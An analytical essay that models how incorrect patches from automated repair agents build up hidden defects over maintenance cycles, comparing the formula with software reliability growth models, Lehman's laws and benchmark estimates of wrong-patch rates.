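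In each maintenance cycle, users report *b* new faults, and a repair agent gets a patch accepted for each one. A share *q* of the accepted patches is wrong, and each wrong patch leaves one hidden defect. In every later cycle, each hidden defect has a chance *s* of being noticed and reported. The agent then repairs it like any other fault, and that repair is also wrong with probability *q*.

Let *H*(*t*) be the number of hidden defects after *t* cycles. In the next cycle, *sH*(*t*) of them surface, so the agent writes *b* + *sH*(*t*) patches and gets a share *q* of them wrong. This gives

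*H*(*t*+1) = *H*(*t*) − *sH*(*t*) + *q*(*b* + *sH*(*t*)) = *H*(*t*)(1 − *s*(1 − *q*)) + *qb*.

Suppose that *b* = 50, *q* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.05, and that the project starts with no hidden defects. The first cycle leaves 10. In the second, half a defect surfaces on average, the agent writes 50.5 patches and 10.1 of them are wrong, so the total is 10 − 0.5 + 10.1 = 19.6. The total stops growing when defects leave as fast as they arrive, which happens at

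*H* = *qb*/(*s*(1 − *q*)) = 10/0.04 = 250.

If *s* is 0.01 instead, the limit is 1,250.

| Cycles | Hidden defects (*s* = 0.05) | Surfacing in the next cycle | Hidden defects (*s* = 0.01) | Surfacing in the next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 97 | 4.8 | 115 | 1.1 |
| 24 | 156 | 7.8 | 219 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 228 | 11.4 | 478 | 4.8 |
| 120 | 248 | 12.4 | 773 | 7.7 |
| Limit | 250 | 12.5 | 1,250 | 12.5 |

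If a cycle is a month, the two projects differ by only 18 hidden defects after a year, but eventually by 1,000. The first project gets halfway to its limit in 17 months, and the second takes more than seven years.

The maintainers can't see these totals and could learn very little about them from their bug tracker. Over the first 12 cycles, each project receives 600 reports of new faults. Hidden defects add 29 reports in the first project and 6 in the second. Ordinary variation in the number of bug reports could easily produce that difference of 23. If the maintainers traced each report back to a faulty patch, the second project would look safer, even though it has more hidden defects.

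In the long run, even that difference disappears, and both projects settle at 62.5 repairs per cycle, 12.5 of which correct earlier repairs. A steady workload therefore shows that the number of hidden defects has stopped growing, but not whether it stopped at 250 or 1,250.

### When a wrong patch leaves several defects

A wrong patch can leave part of the original bug in place and also break something else. If each wrong patch leaves *k* defects on average, the formula becomes

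*H*(*t*+1) = *H*(*t*)(1 − *s*(1 − *qk*)) + *qkb*.

The product *qk* is the average number of defects that one repair leaves behind. As long as this is below 1, the total still levels off at *qkb*/(*s*(1 − *qk*)). With *q* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.05, the limit is about 667 for *k* = 2 and 4,000 for *k* = 4.

At *k* = 5, *qk* reaches 1 and the number of hidden defects grows without limit. Each repair of a surfaced defect leaves one new defect on average, so these repairs do not reduce the total, and the 50 new faults add 50 hidden defects in every cycle, whatever the value of *s*. When *qk* is above 1, finding defects faster makes the total grow faster, because each discovery prompts a repair that leaves more than one defect behind on average. The project would then need to improve its repairs before its bug reports.

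An average of five defects per wrong patch seems high for small bug fixes, but an average of two would be enough if half of the patches were wrong.

### Models of imperfect debugging

Engineers have long used software reliability growth models to estimate how many faults remain in a program from the record of those found so far. Yamada explains in *Software Reliability Modeling Research and Its Brief History in My Career* that most of these models assume perfect debugging, meaning that testers correct every fault they find. Imperfect debugging models drop this assumption.

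In one of Yamada's models, a repair succeeds with a fixed probability and otherwise leaves the fault in place. Repairs never introduce new faults, so failed ones slow the improvement in reliability but can't reverse it. Each successful repair lowers the failure rate by the same proportion. If that proportion is 10%, the average time between failures after 20 attempted repairs is 8.2 times its starting value when every repair succeeds, and 5.5 times when one in five fails.

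*Analysis of Software Fault Removal Policies* (Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi, 2004) uses a model closer to the formula above. In this model, which follows one by Kremer from 1983, each repair lowers the number of faults by one, leaves it unchanged or raises it by one. A wrong patch that leaves one defect keeps the number the same, and one that leaves two raises it. The number of faults falls on average only if a repair is more likely to lower it than to raise it, which is equivalent to *qk* < 1.

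In the model of Gokhale and colleagues, a fault stays in the queue of known faults awaiting repair when its repair fails, and a newly introduced fault joins the same queue, so nobody has to discover either one. By contrast, an overfitting patch passes its tests, so the maintainers close the report while the fault is still in the code. The model therefore describes failed repairs that the developers know about, while *s* exists only because overfitting patches hide their failure.

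Gokhale and colleagues also calculate how miscounting repairs distorts a reliability estimate. In their example, testers have found about 23 faults by release, but developers have removed fewer than 18. Assuming that every known fault has been removed gives an estimate of 0.062 failures per unit of time, while the adjusted estimate is 0.093, which is 50% higher. The difference comes from faults still waiting for repair, which a manager could look up. Overfitting patches would create a similar gap, but the faults causing it would not be on a list of outstanding repairs.

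Repairs can also add faults continuously. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) lists two formulas by Yamada for this situation. One gives the number of faults found by time *t* as

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e<sup>−*dt*</sup>)(1 − *α*/*d*) + *αat*,

where *a* is the number of faults at the start, *αa* is the number added per unit of time and *d* is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. (The original has *b* in place of *d*.) The number of faults still in the program is the slope of this curve divided by *d*, and it settles at *αa*/*d*. That is the rate of arrival divided by the rate of discovery, just as *qb*/(*s*(1 − *q*)) is. In the other formula, the number of added faults grows exponentially and the number remaining has no limit, as when *qk* exceeds 1.

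These parallels show that the build-up formula is a simple member of an established family of models, but they don't provide values for its inputs. Engineers usually fit reliability models to records from a test campaign, in which people are actively looking for faults. In normal use, a fault may take far longer to find.

### Lehman's work on software evolution

The best-known claim that software gets worse as people change it comes from a study of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, analysed 21 sets of observations from its successive releases and proposed three laws. The first is that a system in use keeps changing until replacing it becomes cheaper. The second is that its disorder increases unless somebody works specifically to prevent this. The third is that its growth looks erratic from one release to the next but follows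 a smooth trend over the long run.

Belady and Lehman roughly measured complexity by the share of the system's modules that developers had to touch for each release. Their fitted curve rises from 14% at the start to about two thirds by release 21. The share was also higher when the team worked faster, and they inferred that hurried maintainers tended to remove a fault's symptoms instead of its cause. They were describing incomplete fixes decades before automated repair. But the evidence was thin, because the two measures came from the same data, and they called the correlation statistically inconclusive.

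Belady and Lehman also built a model of how faults pass from release to release, in which each release removes some faults and adds others. If releases add none and remove a fixed proportion, the original faults decline geometrically, as the build-up formula predicts when *q* is 0. If releases add as many as they remove, the total stays constant, but the mix changes to include faults from the original design, from repairs, and from repairs of those repairs. The number of possible histories doubles with every release, and Belady and Lehman argued that this variety makes the system harder to maintain. On their view, a project that has levelled off at 250 hidden defects could still be deteriorating.

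Unlike the build-up formula, another of their models limits the available labour. Let *R* be the hours needed to repair an error and *F* the number of errors that developers make per hour. Each hour of work then creates *RF* hours of repairs. If *RF* reaches 1, repairs take up all the available time. This threshold is similar to the one in the build-up formula, where repairs stop reducing the number of defects when *qk* reaches 1.

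If larger programs also develop more errors, growth stops at a critical size even when *RF* is below 1. Suppose a team works 1,000 hours a month, makes 0.02 errors an hour and needs 10 hours to repair each one, and that every module adds 0.05 errors a month. Repairing the team's own errors takes 200 hours a month. The other 800 are enough to repair the errors from 1,600 modules, so the program can't grow beyond that. If the owner then halves the team, the limit falls to 800 modules, and errors pile up because the program is already larger than the team can maintain. Cheap repair agents would supply more hours and raise the limit, but the extra hours alone wouldn't make each repair more likely to be correct.

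Lehman's *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* later extended the list to eight laws, which apply to programs that serve some real-world activity. Under the seventh, users will see such a program's quality decline unless its maintainers keep adapting it to changing circumstances, because every program contains assumptions about the world and more of them become false over time. Patch A is correct while `is_leap` handles only birth dates from 1900 to 2050. If the project later uses the function to schedule payments up to 2110, patch A becomes a hidden defect even though nobody has changed its code. A project can therefore gain hidden defects even if *q* is zero.

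Later research supports only some of these laws. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed four decades of studies. The main studies of open-source projects all confirmed that successful software keeps changing and growing. Most rejected the law of increasing complexity, often because the programs grew faster over time, although rising complexity should have slowed their growth. The evidence on declining quality was mixed.

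The complexity law is also hard to refute, because it says that complexity increases "unless work is done" to prevent it. If a project's complexity stays level, its developers may be doing that work. In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues cite Lehman for the claim that software quality inherently degrades during maintenance, but they leave out this condition and the mixed evidence that Herraiz and colleagues found. The laws give a reason to watch for decline in a project without review, but they can't predict how fast it will happen.

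### Tests that record the wrong answer

The build-up formula uses the same probability of a correct repair for a defect that surfaces after five years as for a new defect. That is probably too optimistic, because agents add tests along with their patches, and some of those tests record the wrong behaviour as expected.

Suppose an agent submits patch B with a test that `is_leap(2000)` returns false, and the project keeps both. When a user reports the mistake, the correct fix fails that test. An agent that treats existing tests as the specification may then discard the fix, or leave the function wrong and add a special case elsewhere.

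Agents do write such tests, as Xu and Wu found, but their experiment didn't measure how many of them a project would keep.

The formula can include this effect by giving repairs of old defects their own error rate, *u*, which makes the limit *qb*/(*s*(1 − *u*)). With *q* = 0.2, *s* = 0.05 and *u* = 0.6, the limit doubles from 250 to 500, but the total after 12 cycles rises only from 97 to 108. Since locked-in tests accumulate along with the patches, *u* would probably rise over time, making the early months even less useful for predicting the later ones.

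### Code that depends on a defect

Other code can also come to rely on wrong behaviour. If `is_leap` returns false for 2000, a developer who notices that an invoice is a day out may add a day to any period that includes the end of February 2000. This corrects the invoices until someone fixes `is_leap`, after which the program counts the extra day twice. In the formula, a correct patch never leaves a defect, so it misses cases like this one.

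This could raise the error rate as a program ages. *Does Code Decay?*, by Eick, Graves and colleagues, reports that Belady and Lehman's early work found it nearly impossible to add code to an aged system without introducing faults. But it also describes a study of business programs in which complexity, modularity and frequency of change together explained only 12% of the variation in how much repair the programs needed. So *q* may not rise steadily with age or with the number of past changes.

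### Defects that hide one another

The formula also treats each defect as independent. Belady and Lehman assumed instead that some errors are layered, so maintainers must repair one before they can detect the next. For example, patch A's mistake about 2100 has no effect if a faulty date form rejects every year after 2099, so its *s* is zero until somebody fixes the form. That fix is correct, but a new failure follows it, and a maintainer could easily mistake the failure for a regression and undo the fix.

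Layering makes the number of reports harder to interpret. A quiet period may mean that few defects remain or that one fault is blocking access to many others. A burst of reports may follow good repair work. Belady and Lehman also warned that making many changes without exposing them to wider use lets interrelated faults accumulate, and that these are much harder to untangle than separate faults. Agents that merge dozens of changes between releases would create the same conditions.

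### Better models that search old code

The omissions so far mostly make the formula too optimistic. Leaving out improvements in models could bias it the other way, since a newer model can search old code for faults before users encounter them. This would raise *s*, and the same model might also have a lower *q*.

The project with *s* = 0.01 has 478 hidden defects after 60 cycles. If a new model raises *s* to 0.2, about 96 of them surface in the next cycle, nearly twice the usual number of new faults. The limit falls from 1,250 to 62.5, or to about 13 if *q* also drops to 0.05. Hidden defects from earlier years are therefore not necessarily permanent. The maintainers would see a sudden rise in bug reports while the code was improving.

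A search can also report faults that don't exist, and repairing correct code creates new defects. The small models that Wang-Lin and colleagues ran in a loop usually broke correct programs more often than they repaired faulty ones. Suppose a search raises *s* from 0.01 to 0.05 but also prompts 200 needless patches per cycle, one in five of which leaves a defect. The limit would be 1,250, the same as without the search. A search is much more useful if the agent must first show that a fault exists, for example with a failing test whose expected answer doesn't come from the agent's reading of the code.

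### Measured and unmeasured inputs

Counting a project's bug reports gives *b* + *sH*. Separating *b* from *sH* requires tracing each report to the change that caused it. Yamada's second model of imperfect debugging has the same difficulty, as it assumes that nobody can tell whether a failure comes from an original fault or an introduced one.

Researchers have measured *q* only on benchmarks and with different judges. Estimates for patches that passed SWE-bench's tests include 11% from PatchDiff and 19.8% from SWE-ABS. As *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, with *s* = 0.05, the limit rises from 111 to 429. A project could narrow this range by checking a random sample of its own merged patches.

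There is no comparable figure for *k*. The studies of agent patches record whether a patch is wrong, and sometimes how, but not how many separate defects it leaves. In a live project, *u* and the damage from needless repairs are also unknown.

The largest gap is *s*, which none of the follow-up studies of merged changes measures. In the formula, the share of patches whose defects surface in the next cycle is *q* multiplied by *s*, so very different projects can have the same share.

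| Share of patches wrong (*q*) | Chance of surfacing per cycle (*s*) | Patches whose defects surface in the next cycle | Limit on hidden defects (*b* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 56 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1% | 250 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1% | 2,500 |

Using a single value of *s* is also a simplification. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that a program has a few faults that cause frequent failures and many that rarely cause any, which it describes as consistent with engineering experience. Suppose half of the wrong patches leave defects with a 9% chance of surfacing per cycle, and the other half leave defects with a 1% chance. The average for new defects is still 5%, but the limit is 694 hidden defects instead of 250, and 625 of them have the 1% chance because the others surface sooner.

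Overfitting patches probably have a lower *s* than ordinary bugs, because they have already passed tests that would catch the most obvious faults. Researchers could measure *s* for these patches by taking patches that projects merged some years ago, using newer tests to find the wrong ones, and checking when, if ever, somebody reported each defect. This method would miss defects that the newer tests can't expose.
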